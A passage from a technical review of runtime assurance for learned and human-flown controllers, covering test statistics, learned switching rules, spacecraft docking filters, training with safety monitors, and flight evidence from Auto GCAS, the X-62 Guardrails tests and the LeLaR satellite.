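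The runs must be independent, since repeating a simulation a hundred times with the same seed gives only one result. The mission study's margins of about nine percentage points are calculated as if its 108 runs were independent, but these runs share three layouts and three seeds. If layout and seed entirely decided the outcome, the study would have only nine independent results. Nine runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, compared with 2.7% for 108 runs.

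The runs must also represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. Tests concentrated near the edge of the recoverable set are good at finding faults, but their failure rate isn't the failure rate in normal operation. To estimate the normal rate from the test rate, engineers need to know how often the vehicle gets near that edge.

This kind of testing falls far short of what is needed to verify aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. At a constant failure rate, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target requires about three billion hours without a failure. A hundred ten-second simulations total 17 minutes. Even if they represented ordinary flight perfectly and none failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 11 an hour.

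Ranking two designs takes far fewer runs, particularly when both face the same starting states and faults. Only runs in which exactly one design fails help to separate them. Suppose there are three such runs in a hundred, and design A fails in all three. If the designs were equally good, the same design would fail in all three 25% of the time, so this is weak evidence against A. If there were six such runs and A failed in all of them, the chance would be about 3%.

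## What direct comparisons of assurance logic have found

Lookahead rules can be unsafe, and switching at the edge of the recoverable set can be needlessly strict. Miller and colleagues therefore treated choosing a switching rule as an optimization problem. They looked for the rule that keeps the system safe and, subject to that, scores highest on whatever the operator values, then compared it with standard lookahead rules.

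### Turning safety into a penalty

In their formulation, every step earns a reward between 0 and r_max. To maximize utilization, for instance, a step earns 1 if the untrusted controller is in charge and 0 otherwise. A reward i steps ahead counts only γⁱ times as much, where γ is slightly less than 1, so the total can never exceed

r_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max/(1 − γ).

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.995, this limit is 200.

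Reinforcement learning can search for the rule with the highest total reward, but it would allow a crash if the reward were high enough. Miller and colleagues prevent this by giving unsafe states a penalty that outweighs any possible reward. The penalty must be large enough to do this even if the crash comes late, when discounting has reduced the penalty.

Suppose the plant has n states, its next state is always predictable, and the switching rule depends only on the present state. If the system takes n steps without crashing, it must have visited some state twice, and it will repeat the same loop forever. Any crash therefore comes at a step k smaller than n. Miller and colleagues set the reward in unsafe states to

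p = −r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)).

Discounting multiplies this by γᵏ at step k. Since k is smaller than n, the result still outweighs r_max/(1 − γ), the most any rule could earn.

Every rule that leads to a crash then has a negative total, while every safe rule has a total of at least zero. If the highest total is negative, no safe rule exists. Otherwise, the rule with that total is safe, and it is also the best safe rule under the original rewards because the penalty never applies to safe rules.

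For γ = 0.995, n = 400 and r_max = 1, the penalty is about 1,485 points. A crash at step 399 would subtract 201 points after discounting, just over the limit of 200.

### From the theorem to a trained network

The theorem covers only the exact optimum, but Miller and colleagues trained neural networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a network in small steps using results from sample runs. PPO may produce a rule that is safe but mediocre, or one that still crashes from states that were rare in training, so the evidence that the final network is safe comes from tests. The researchers trained each network for 20 rounds of 200,000 simulated steps, tested it after every round, and kept the best performer among the versions that had tested safe.

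Engineers can use the proof to check an imperfect network, because any fixed rule with a total of zero or more is safe even if it isn't optimal. On a predictable plant, however, calculating the total means following one run to see whether it crashes, and the result applies only to that run's starting state.

The number of states is also far too large to use for n. For the 100 million grid points of a four-variable model, the penalty would be a number with about 218,000 digits. Miller and colleagues instead set n to the length of a training run, which was 150 steps for cruise control and 400 for the other scenarios. By the same arithmetic, the penalty for a crash during the run is then larger than the total reward possible in that run. Crashes after the run ends aren't covered, so a car that finished the run 10 m from the barrier at 20 m/s would count as safe.

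Random outcomes weaken the argument further. Suppose a risky maneuver earns 10 extra points but causes a crash at step 200 in 1% of runs. With a penalty of 1,485, the crashes lower the average total by only about 6 points, so the risky rule still has the higher total. For systems with random behavior, Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the smallest probability of any n-step path. If each of 400 steps had two equally likely outcomes, the penalty would have 124 digits and be useless for training.

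### How the learned switch performed

In all five scenarios, a vehicle or group of vehicles follows a leader. The table shows results for the starting conditions used in training. The time to collision shown is the smallest value during the run.

| Scenario | Utilization: simulation | Utilization: reachability | Utilization: learned | Time to collision: reachability | Time to collision: learned |
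|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 69.8% | 12.1% | 54.3% | 123 ms | 680 ms |
| Vehicle in 2D | 69.0% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 153 ms | 86 ms |
| Vehicle in 2D with obstacle | 51.6% | 77.9% | 52.8% | 32 ms | 194 ms |
| Aircraft in 3D | 66.2% | 64.6% | 89.0% | 506 ms | 639 ms |
| Fleet of four followers | not reported | 53.8% | 46.7% | 0.95 ms | 212 ms |

The learned switch had higher utilization than reachability in three scenarios and lower in the obstacle and fleet scenarios. Miller and colleagues conclude that training found safe but suboptimal rules in those two. Reachability may also have gained some of its utilization there by leaving almost no margin. Measured by time to collision, it came within 32 ms of a violation in one and within 1 ms in the other. The learned switch had a clear advantage over plain simulation only for the 3D aircraft.

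The comparison also depends heavily on starting conditions. In 100 runs with randomized conditions, reachability's utilization fell from 65% to 48% for the 3D aircraft and from 36% to 7% for the 2D vehicle without an obstacle. The learned switch's utilization stayed at 89% for the aircraft and rose slightly to 57% for the vehicle. Neither method violated safety in these runs, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% per scenario.

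In one variation of the cruise-control test, the reachability logic's smallest time to collision was −19 seconds, and Miller and colleagues treat negative values as violations. This is hard to explain because the logic was supposed to use an exact recoverable set. The vehicle may have started outside that set, or the measure may be at fault, since distance divided by closing speed is also negative when two vehicles are safely moving apart. Without an explanation, this result is weak evidence against reachability.

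When Miller and colleagues instead rewarded the cruise-control system for staying in position behind the leader, utilization of the untrusted controller fell from 65% to 6%, and the car followed slightly more closely. The untrusted controller always accelerates or brakes as hard as it can, so the smoother backup was apparently better at the task.

The learned switch loses some of the advantages of runtime assurance. It learns how one untrusted controller behaves, and it may leave that controller in charge in states from which the backup could not recover. If engineers retrain the controller, they have to retest the switch and perhaps retrain it too. The switch is also a neural network, although this part of the design was supposed to be easy to verify.

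#### Goals that the system must eventually reach

Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, extended the method to requirements such as reaching a target region. Under such requirements, there may be no best rule. Suppose a vehicle earns rewards by shuttling between two places but must visit a third at some point. It can always increase its total by delaying the visit longer, but it breaks the requirement if it never goes. Zeitler and colleagues prove that a rule can still come as close to the upper limit on the total as the designer likes.

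In the experiments, the aircraft had a deadline, and the penalty again depended on the length of the run. PPO found rules that met every requirement in all test runs of three aircraft scenarios. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another learning algorithm, used the same penalty and succeeded in two scenarios, but in the third its aircraft never flew to the target. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find a good rule. A third method, constrained policy optimization, met the requirements in only one scenario, but it trained for about 2 million steps, compared with 8 million for the others.

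### A learned switch that engineers can read

In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) built a learned switch from weighted sums of nine quantities instead of a neural network, so that engineers could inspect the rule. The quantities describe the drone's distance from the edge of its permitted airspace, its velocity, the wind, and whether the backup has already taken over. The backup turns off the drone's six rotors and opens a parachute, so the drone cannot return to its mission.

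The reward is −1 for leaving the airspace and −α for opening the parachute. If the parachute reliably keeps the drone inside and we ignore discounting, opening it gives a higher expected reward when the probability of leaving is higher than α. With α = 0.1, the best rule would keep the parachute closed at a 9% risk of leaving. Unlike Miller and colleagues' penalty, this reward explicitly trades safety for completed missions.

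Training was difficult because the algorithm learns by trying random actions, and a random parachute deployment ends the mission. With a 1% chance of deployment at each step, fewer than 1% of 500-step flights would reach the end. In the first attempts, the parachute opened on every flight. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting from weights learned on flights where a simple rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

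They then compared the learned switch with that simple rule in a detailed simulator, on one route with random wind. Without either, the drone left its airspace in about a quarter of flights. The learned switch gave a better trade-off between safety and unnecessary deployments than the rule across the settings tested, but the paper reports this comparison only as curves.

The simple rule was a weak baseline because it ignored speed and wind. A similar rule for the car would have to trigger braking 90 m from the barrier to be safe at 30 m/s, even though a car traveling at 10 m/s needs only 10 m. Using the stopping-distance formula would avoid most of this unnecessarily early braking without any learning. A weighted sum can't reproduce that formula exactly, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A straight line that gives the right distances at 10 and 30 m/s would require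 50 m at 20 m/s, where 40 m is enough.

### Four designs for spacecraft docking

The 2021 paper *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* compares switching with filters that correct the controller's commands. Each approach has an explicit version, which uses a formula for the safe set, and an implicit version, which simulates a backup controller.

A 12 kg spacecraft starts 9.85 km from its target. Its speed in meters per second must stay below 0.2 + 0.0041r, where r is its distance from the target in meters. This allows 4.3 m/s at 1 km but only 0.6 m/s at 100 m. The speed along each axis must also stay below 10 m/s. The main controller does not account for either limit.

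The explicit designs need a proof that the thrusters can always enforce the limits. The required acceleration in the published proof is as high as 0.29 m/s², but it is compared with a thrust of 1 newton without dividing by the spacecraft's mass. Dividing by the mass shows that the thrusters can supply only 0.083 m/s² along each axis. The conclusion still appears to be right, because the 10 m/s limit rules out the proof's worst case. At 10 m/s along one axis, slowing down in time requires about 0.04 m/s².

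All four designs enforced the limits in the simulations. Computing times are averages over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest design.

| Design | Computing time | Behavior near the speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 | Follows the limit |
| Explicit filter | 3.25 | Intervenes before reaching the limit |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 | Chatters |
| Implicit filter | 13.33 | Looks the same as the explicit filter |

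Simulating the backup added much more computing time than optimizing the command. It made switching 11 times slower and filtering four times slower. Among designs that simulated the backup, filtering took only 18% longer than switching.

The two switches used different backups, which weakens the chattering as evidence about switching. The explicit switch's backup command held the spacecraft exactly on the speed limit, while the implicit switch's backup steered it toward a fuel-free parking orbit around the target, so each takeover moved the spacecraft away from the main controller's objective. Testing both switches with the same backup would show how much the method of checking contributed to the chattering.

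The implicit designs also simulated only five seconds of the backup maneuver. In that time, the thrusters can change the speed along an axis by at most 0.4 m/s. Five seconds is too short to show that the spacecraft would reach its parking orbit, and simulating long enough to show this would make the implicit designs even slower.

The study recommends explicit designs where engineers can find a suitable safe set, switching where computing power is scarce or simulations must run faster than real time, and filters for physical tests and operations. The computing times support the first two recommendations. The main support for the third is that filters intervene more smoothly, which the study shows in plots but does not measure.

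### Training a controller with runtime assurance active

RTA can also run while a controller is being trained, so that the controller can experiment without crashing. But the controller may come to depend on it. For example, a car's controller could accelerate toward a barrier every time, earn the reward for a safe stop when the backup controller brakes, and never learn to brake on its own.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, examined this risk by training 880 controllers. An *ablation study* removes parts of a system one at a time to find out what each contributes. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. The researchers used PPO and SAC, the same four kinds of RTA as the docking study, and five training set-ups:

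1. no RTA;
2. no RTA, but a penalty for violating a safety limit;
3. RTA without a penalty;
4. RTA with a penalty for each intervention;
5. RTA, with its corrected command entered in the training data in place of the controller's own.

They trained ten controllers with different random seeds for each combination and tested each one 100 times, both with and without RTA. A controller depends on RTA if its performance drops sharply without it.

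Failed replications partly motivated the study. When Hamilton and colleagues reran published work on safe reinforcement learning, they found that some researchers had given their own method easier starting conditions, tuned only that method, or made the unprotected controllers learn to continue after a crash. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once the comparison was fair.

#### Does the controller become dependent?

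Some controllers performed much worse without RTA. With implicit switching and no penalty, PPO controllers in the 2D task docked in 92% of runs with RTA but only 34% without it. Penalizing interventions during training narrowed the gap, to 73% with RTA and 46% without it. The next table shows results for PPO controllers trained with that penalty. Violations are the average number of steps per run on which the spacecraft broke a safety limit when RTA was off.

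| RTA used in training | 2D: docked with RTA / without | 2D: violations without RTA | 3D: docked with RTA / without | 3D: violations without RTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 88% / 89% | 1.2 | 94% / 93% | 1.0 |
| Explicit filter | 93% / 80% | 152.8 | 89% / 89% | 6.0 |
| Implicit switching | 73% / 46% | 147.6 | 89% / 92% | 1.2 |
| Implicit filter | 95% / 77% | 156.4 | 3% / 0% | 77.6 |

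Docking rates alone don't show how much controllers trained with the explicit filter depend on it. Without it, they still docked in 80% of 2D runs but broke a limit on about 153 steps per run. Keeping RTA on in operation would prevent most of these violations, but it would have to intervene far more often for such a controller, so any monitor failure would be much more likely to lead to a violation.

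Hamilton and colleagues conclude that explicit switching is the best kind of runtime assurance for training. They suggest that a switch leaves the controller more freedom to explore because it intervenes only at the last moment, whereas a filter restricts the controller earlier.

The penalties may explain the results better. Each intervention lowered a controller's score by only 0.001 points, while each step over the speed limit lowered it by at least 0.1 and docking raised it by 1. Judging by the scores, some kinds of RTA also seem to have let the spacecraft slightly exceed the limit. With explicit switching active, 2D controllers trained without a penalty averaged 242 interventions and a score of −22.5, about what we would expect if nearly every intervention came with a small speeding violation. If training with penalties included the one for speeding, it gave controllers under explicit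 switching a strong incentive to stay away from the limit.

Implicit switching fits this explanation. In 2D, its controllers had positive scores when trained without a penalty, so RTA was apparently preventing speeding, and controllers trained with the tiny intervention penalty still depended on RTA. In 3D, controllers trained without a penalty scored −33, and those trained with penalties learned to fly safely on their own. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, so nobody can yet separate that effect from the effect of RTA type in these results.

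#### How much of the difference is chance?

The study's second set-up gives an unintended measure of random variation. It uses no RTA in training, so its results should not depend on the kind of RTA, yet the paper lists separate results for each kind. The 2D docking rates without RTA are 68%, 69%, 76% and 93%, so apparently identical set-ups can differ by 25 percentage points even after averaging over ten controllers. Explicit switching's lead over the two filters in the 2D docking rates is smaller than that, so chance could explain it much more easily than the difference between one violation per run and 150.

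The 3D result for the implicit filter probably reflects a fault in that filter, so it is weak evidence about implicit filters in general. The filter intervened on nearly every step, and three training set-ups produced identical average scores, so the controllers had no influence on the outcome. Controllers trained without RTA docked in 80% of runs with the filter off, but in only 3% with it on.

#### Which set-up trains best?

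Penalizing violations without RTA was consistently among the best set-ups. For PPO, it gave docking rates of 68–93% in 2D and 79–89% in 3D, with about one violation per run. Explicit switching with a penalty did about as well, at 89% in 2D and 93% in 3D. RTA therefore brought no clear gain in the finished controller, and its main benefit was safety during training. That benefit is essential on real hardware but matters little in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

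Training PPO on corrected commands instead of the controller's own worked badly. None of the resulting controllers docked without RTA, and on the pendulum task they lasted only 65 of 200 steps on average. Hamilton and colleagues blame a lack of exploration. Another likely cause is that PPO's calculations assume the controller itself chose the recorded commands. SAC, which can learn from commands that came from elsewhere, balanced the pendulum well with this set-up.

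The study also concludes that PPO benefits more from RTA than SAC does, but the docking results are not enough to confirm this. In every set-up, SAC controllers docked in at most 4% of runs without RTA, and the researchers note that the rewards were chosen with PPO in mind.

#### Later training studies

Two studies from 2026 report larger benefits from protection during training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Removing the RTA override and its penalty shortened the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The cart and quadrotor also strayed further from their targets. The test removed the override and the penalty together, so it's unclear which one helped, but Hamilton and colleagues' results make the penalty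 a plausible explanation.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of protection, which removes unsafe actions from the list before the controller chooses. In grid worlds with lava, protected controllers earned high rewards early in training and committed few violations. Unprotected controllers reached reasonable rewards but violated safety throughout. Choosing from a reduced list avoids the mismatch between chosen and executed commands, but a controller that was never offered an unsafe action may fail to avoid it once the full list is restored.

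### What carries over from one task to another

Doing the safety analysis in advance consistently saved time during operation. The explicit docking designs were 4 to 11 times faster than their implicit counterparts. Miller and colleagues' learned switch took 3 to 6 ms per decision in every scenario, while reachability took from 5 ms for cruise control to 876 ms for the fleet. Among the slower methods, simulation was faster than reachability in RTAEval's tests and most of Miller and colleagues' scenarios, but for their 3D aircraft simulation took 361 ms and reachability took 193 ms.

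Designs that intervened less often usually used more information. Lazarus and colleagues' switch took account of speed and wind, which the distance rule ignored. Miller and colleagues' switch had learned how the untrusted controller behaves. In the 2026 comparison of backup-based filters, gatekeeper had an advantage because it predicted the untrusted controller's behavior further ahead. The safety argument then depends on this extra information. If the wind reading is wrong or the controller changes, the less conservative design may fail first.

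Utilization rankings do not carry over reliably from one task to another. Reachability had less than a quarter of the learned switch's utilization in cruise control but about one and a half times as much in the obstacle scenario. Chattering depends on the backup and the return rule, and whether a trained controller becomes dependent on runtime assurance varies with the penalty, the task and the random seed. Engineers can use the published computing times to narrow down their options, but they need to measure utilization and dependence on their own vehicle, with the backup and starting conditions it will have in operation.

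## Evidence from aircraft and spacecraft in flight

A flight can show that runtime assurance (RTA) runs on real hardware or that it intervenes correctly, and years of service can show that it prevents accidents. The best evidence of prevented accidents comes from Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, where the untrusted controller is a human pilot. Flights with neural networks in control have shown less about RTA, partly because the monitor doesn't need to intervene when the network behaves well.

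### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Working aircraft sometimes crash into the ground because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. According to U.S. Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA.

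Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map. Skoog's NASA slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, list its steps: predict the escape path, predict where the threat will be, decide whether the aircraft needs to evade, then evade and give notice. Because the system predicts the escape path as well as the pilot's present path, it avoids the main flaw of simple lookahead rules. To escape, the aircraft rolls to wings-level and then makes a 5 g pull, in which the wings produce five times the lift of level flight.

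A simple calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle γ and a constant speed V, and pulls up with n times the lift of level flight. Before it levels out, it loses

(V²/g) ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)].

An aircraft diving at 30° and 200 m/s loses 134 m of altitude in a 5 g pull-up. If it is banked and needs two seconds to roll level first, it loses another 200 m, so it must begin recovering at least 334 m above the ground. From a 60° dive, the total is 827 m. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore be too low for steep dives or needlessly high for shallow ones.

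Lockheed Martin describes the maneuver as starting at the last instant. Fighter pilots dive toward the ground on purpose and usually recover by themselves, so a late start avoids many unnecessary pull-ups that might lead them to switch the system off. In the 30° dive, starting one second earlier would mean starting 100 m higher, where a pilot might still be about to pull up. But a late start leaves less room for errors in the terrain map or the aircraft's position. The pilot can override the system if it activates wrongly, but the override doesn't help if the system fails to activate.

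### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an earlier article by AFRL gives 10 and 11. The counts probably differ because they were published at different times. The two higher counts are undated, so the current total may be higher.

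Some of these cases are strong evidence because the pilot could not have reacted in time. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes one, counted as the fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-g training maneuver. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the pilot then woke and pulled harder. Both contributed to the recovery, but without the system the pilot would probably not have had time to wake up.

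The U.S. Air Force also describes a 2001 crash in which an F-16 without the system hit the ground, killing a test pilot and a photographer. The commander of the pilot's former squadron said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

The number of saves is not enough to estimate how often Auto GCAS fails. Lockheed Martin and AFRL do not report how many unnecessary pull-ups it has made or how many crashes it should have prevented but didn't. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the squadron that had tested the system was still testing fixes for problems found in the field. AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Twelve saves are too few to confirm this, because even with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 22%.

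The system is spreading to other aircraft. AFRL says it transitioned to the F-35 fighter in 2019, and an article in Aviation Week reports plans for two Navy aircraft, the Super Hornet and the Growler. Israel will install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), the U.S. Air Force reports that it is also upgrading the F-16 system. More aircraft should eventually provide more evidence, but the F-16's record does not automatically apply to other types. Each type rolls and climbs differently, so engineers have to test the predicted escape again.

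### Guardrails on the X-62

Auto GCAS takes full control for a few seconds, whereas Guardrails, the blending filter that Singletary and colleagues developed, can share control with the pilot for much longer. They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments with autonomous flight. In five flights, they completed 14 test points in which Guardrails had to enforce limits on load factor, altitude and position while a human pilot deliberately tried to break them.

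#### A simple model and a wide turn

Guardrails predicts the aircraft's motion with only eight variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the force the pilot feels in multiples of gravity. The model treats the aircraft as a point that always moves in the direction of its nose, and it leaves out wind. It also assumes that the roll rate and load factor approach their commanded values smoothly, without overshooting.

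The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to whichever side is shorter. For a bank angle φ, a level turn requires a load factor of 1/cos φ and has a radius of

V²/(g tan φ).

At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, an aircraft in a level turn has a load factor of 2 and a turn radius of about 2.4 km. If it is flying straight at a boundary, it needs at least that much room plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. A 180° turn takes about 37 seconds, so the filter must predict much further ahead than it would for a car that can brake to a stop in four seconds.

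The flights used a single straight boundary, or geofence, which an aircraft can fly away from indefinitely after turning around. In an enclosed area, the aircraft would eventually reach the other side, so the backup would need to end differently, such as in a circling pattern.

#### What happened at the limits

| Limits tested | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor of 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
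| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with mild bouncing |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll toward it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and did not cross it |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both with the nose about 5° down | The aircraft banked to about 60° and pulled up; the pilot later took over |
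| All three | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The aircraft respected the fence and floor, with slight load-factor overshoots |

The geofence results are the strongest evidence that Guardrails intervenes correctly, because the system had to coordinate roll and lift while the pilot gave opposing commands. In one of the combined tests, it returned control when the pilot turned away from the fence, then intervened again when the pilot turned back. Singletary and colleagues believe these tests were the first use of a controller based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

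The load-factor results are weaker evidence for the method. Guardrails enforced this limit by clamping the command, so a request for 7 g, for example, became 4 g. Clamping is sufficient in the model, where the load factor cannot overshoot its command, but on the real aircraft it did overshoot. The 14 successes therefore include tests in which the aircraft briefly exceeded a stated limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest clamping to a slightly lower value or using a better model of the actuators.

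The limits can also conflict. In one combined test, the aircraft banked to 75°. Holding altitude at that angle requires 3.9 g, which left almost no margin under the 4 g cap for pulling up from the altitude floor. Guardrails kept the aircraft above the floor in this test, but a faster descent at the same bank angle would have left less room to recover.

#### What the pilots noticed

A blending rule that gave the backup more control would reduce the bouncing near the altitude limits but leave the pilot less authority. In the altitude test, the pilot always kept some authority. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the floor, which made part of the safe airspace harder to use.

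Some maneuvers caused a rapid loss of speed, which Guardrails was not designed to prevent. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Without such limits, a filter can keep an aircraft above a floor and inside a fence while letting it approach a stall, where the wings no longer provide enough lift.

The tests also leave open how Guardrails would perform with an AI pilot. The safety theorem covers a wide range of untrusted commands, but software can change its commands faster than a human pilot can, and the model's simple lags may be less accurate for such fast changes. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that AI has since flown the same aircraft, using infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against another jet. Those flights are evidence of what the AI can do, but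 a test of Guardrails would have to let the AI push against the limits as the human pilots did.

### Neural networks and drones with RTA

In 2022, Cofer and colleagues flight-tested a collision-avoidance neural network with RTA. Cofer's earlier taxiing demonstration had shown that RTA could keep an aircraft safe despite defects in its neural network. A flight test adds real motion, sensors and delays, but a few flights can't show how many collisions the system would prevent in service, because collisions are too rare.

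NASA has tested related functions on drones intended for use in cities. Ancel (2024) describes a design that runs independently of the unassured autopilot, estimates risk during the flight and can start a contingency maneuver automatically or through the pilot. The tests examine whether these functions work together in flight, but they do not provide an accident record comparable to that of Auto GCAS.

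### LeLaR: a monitor that never had to act

On October 30, 2025, a neural network turned a satellite in orbit to a commanded direction. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe this as the first successful demonstration of an AI-based attitude controller in space. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kg and has three internal wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. The researchers trained the network entirely in simulation.

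A monitor called the Safety Cage ran in parallel with the controller. It could shut the network down if a measured value exceeded its limit. The main limits were:

- a rotation rate of 20° per second about each axis;
- wheel speeds of 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 rpm on the third;
- a change in wheel speed of 100 rpm per second;
- an experiment lasting 15 minutes.

The software also clipped wheel commands to keep them within their limits, so it could correct a command without shutting the network down.

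#### Doing nothing as a backup

The backup is an idle state in which the satellite sends no commands to its wheels or magnetic actuators. After a set time, it also turns the wheels off. The satellite may then tumble, but it has solar panels on all its long sides and collects more power than it uses. Operators on the ground decide when to reset it.

The idle state is a good example of a backup that needs very little to work. In orbit, the wheels sometimes failed to respond for up to about 20 seconds after starting, a delay that the simulation had not included. A backup that used the wheels to stop the rotation could have had the same delay, but the idle state does not need them.

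Stopping a spinning wheel is still hazardous because the wheel passes its rotation to the satellite. By a rough estimate from the published wheel and satellite data, stopping a wheel from 1,500 rpm would turn a satellite at rest at about 12° per second. Stopping the wheel on the third axis from 700 rpm would turn it at about 24° per second, because the satellite is much easier to turn on that axis. The wheel limits therefore keep the spin moderate, but they don't by themselves guarantee that it stays within the 20° limit.

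The monitor may also detect a violation late. At the maximum permitted wheel acceleration, the satellite's rotation rate about the third axis can increase by about 3.5° per second every second. If the monitor checks once a second, as the control loop does, the rate could reach 23.5° per second before the shutdown. A small excess may be harmless for this satellite, but engineers who had to enforce the limit strictly would need to trigger the shutdown earlier.

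#### What the quiet monitor proves

The network kept the final error below 1° on every axis. It settled more slowly than in simulation, taking 44 to 96 seconds in one series of seven turns, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. Djebko and colleagues measured direction by adding up gyroscope readings, without an independent reference. The results therefore show good control only relative to the gyroscope, and a gyroscope error could corrupt the input to both the controller and the rotation-rate monitor.

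The Safety Cage did not intervene in any experiment. The researchers had retrained the network to avoid rates above 10° per second, half the shutdown limit, which made an intervention unlikely. The lack of interventions is evidence that the network stayed within its limits and that the monitor caused no false shutdowns in those runs, but not that the monitor would have detected a real failure or shut the network down in time.

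### Staged testing on the way to orbit

A second satellite project shows how engineers can find faults before launch. The controller grew out of research at AFRL, and Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe how the team tested it in stages:

1. Thousands of runs used a simple simulation, followed by tests in a more detailed one.
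2. In ten tests, the network ran on the spacecraft's type of processor, connected to a simulator.
3. In eight tests, the team added real attitude-control hardware.
4. The network then flew on a small satellite in orbit.

At every stage, the network's commands affected the next state it received. The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between turns. They also uncovered an error in how those commands were calculated.

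In orbit, the network had to point a sensor within 30° of a target direction while keeping it at least 45° from the Sun. Both are possible only while the Sun is at least 15° from the target direction. As the Sun approached, the network correctly prioritized avoiding it and turned the sensor away from the target. Attitudes in the simulations typically differed from those in flight by less than 5°. However, the team ran these comparisons after the flight, using the actual starting conditions. They show that the simulations represented the spacecraft well, which is easier than predicting a flight in advance.

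#### A correct warning that needs interpretation

The satellite data also provided a test of BetterNet, a monitor that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the network will meet its requirements. The predicted outcome began to worsen at about 900 seconds, giving nearly six minutes' warning before the sensor left the permitted range around the target at about 1,250 seconds.

But the network missed the target because it was avoiding the Sun. If the warning had triggered a switch, RTA would have replaced a controller that was behaving correctly. A monitor for mission performance should therefore not automatically count as a safety monitor. One correct prediction is also little evidence of how often BetterNet gives false warnings.

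Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of the RTA guardrails to future work, so the published flight supports the staged tests and the learned controller but does not yet show that the guardrails can intervene correctly in orbit. Such gaps are common; Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, reviewed 203 papers and found that most of the evidence still comes from simulation.

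### Making the monitor intervene on purpose

Engineers can test runtime assurance (RTA) without waiting for a learned controller to fail. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the safety of a hypothetical flight called Have Leash, in which a neural network would bring an aircraft back into formation while RTA kept it inside a geofence and away from the other aircraft. In some tests, engineers would replace the network with a scripted controller that creates a specific danger, to see whether RTA responds. A human pilot would be ready to take over if it didn't.

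The scripted tests examine the monitor and backup, while the network tests show how often the controller needs them. A normal flight mixes these two questions together. Guardrails had human pilots fly at the limits, which served much the same purpose as a script.

For spacecraft, some of this work can happen on the ground. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes a test in which drones stood in for spacecraft under neural-network control. The test is useful mainly because it includes real disturbances. If 1 m in the laboratory represents 1 km in space, a position error of 1 cm becomes 10 m. A drone flies in air and has different motors, so such a test cannot reproduce the spacecraft's own hardware. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a ground demonstration by Abate and colleagues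 in which a backup controller intervened to maintain a line of sight.

InnoCube's operators can change the Safety Cage limits by radio, so they could test an intervention in orbit without endangering the satellite. For example, they could temporarily set the rotation limit below the speed of an ordinary turn, then check whether the monitor shuts the controller down and how the satellite moves afterward.
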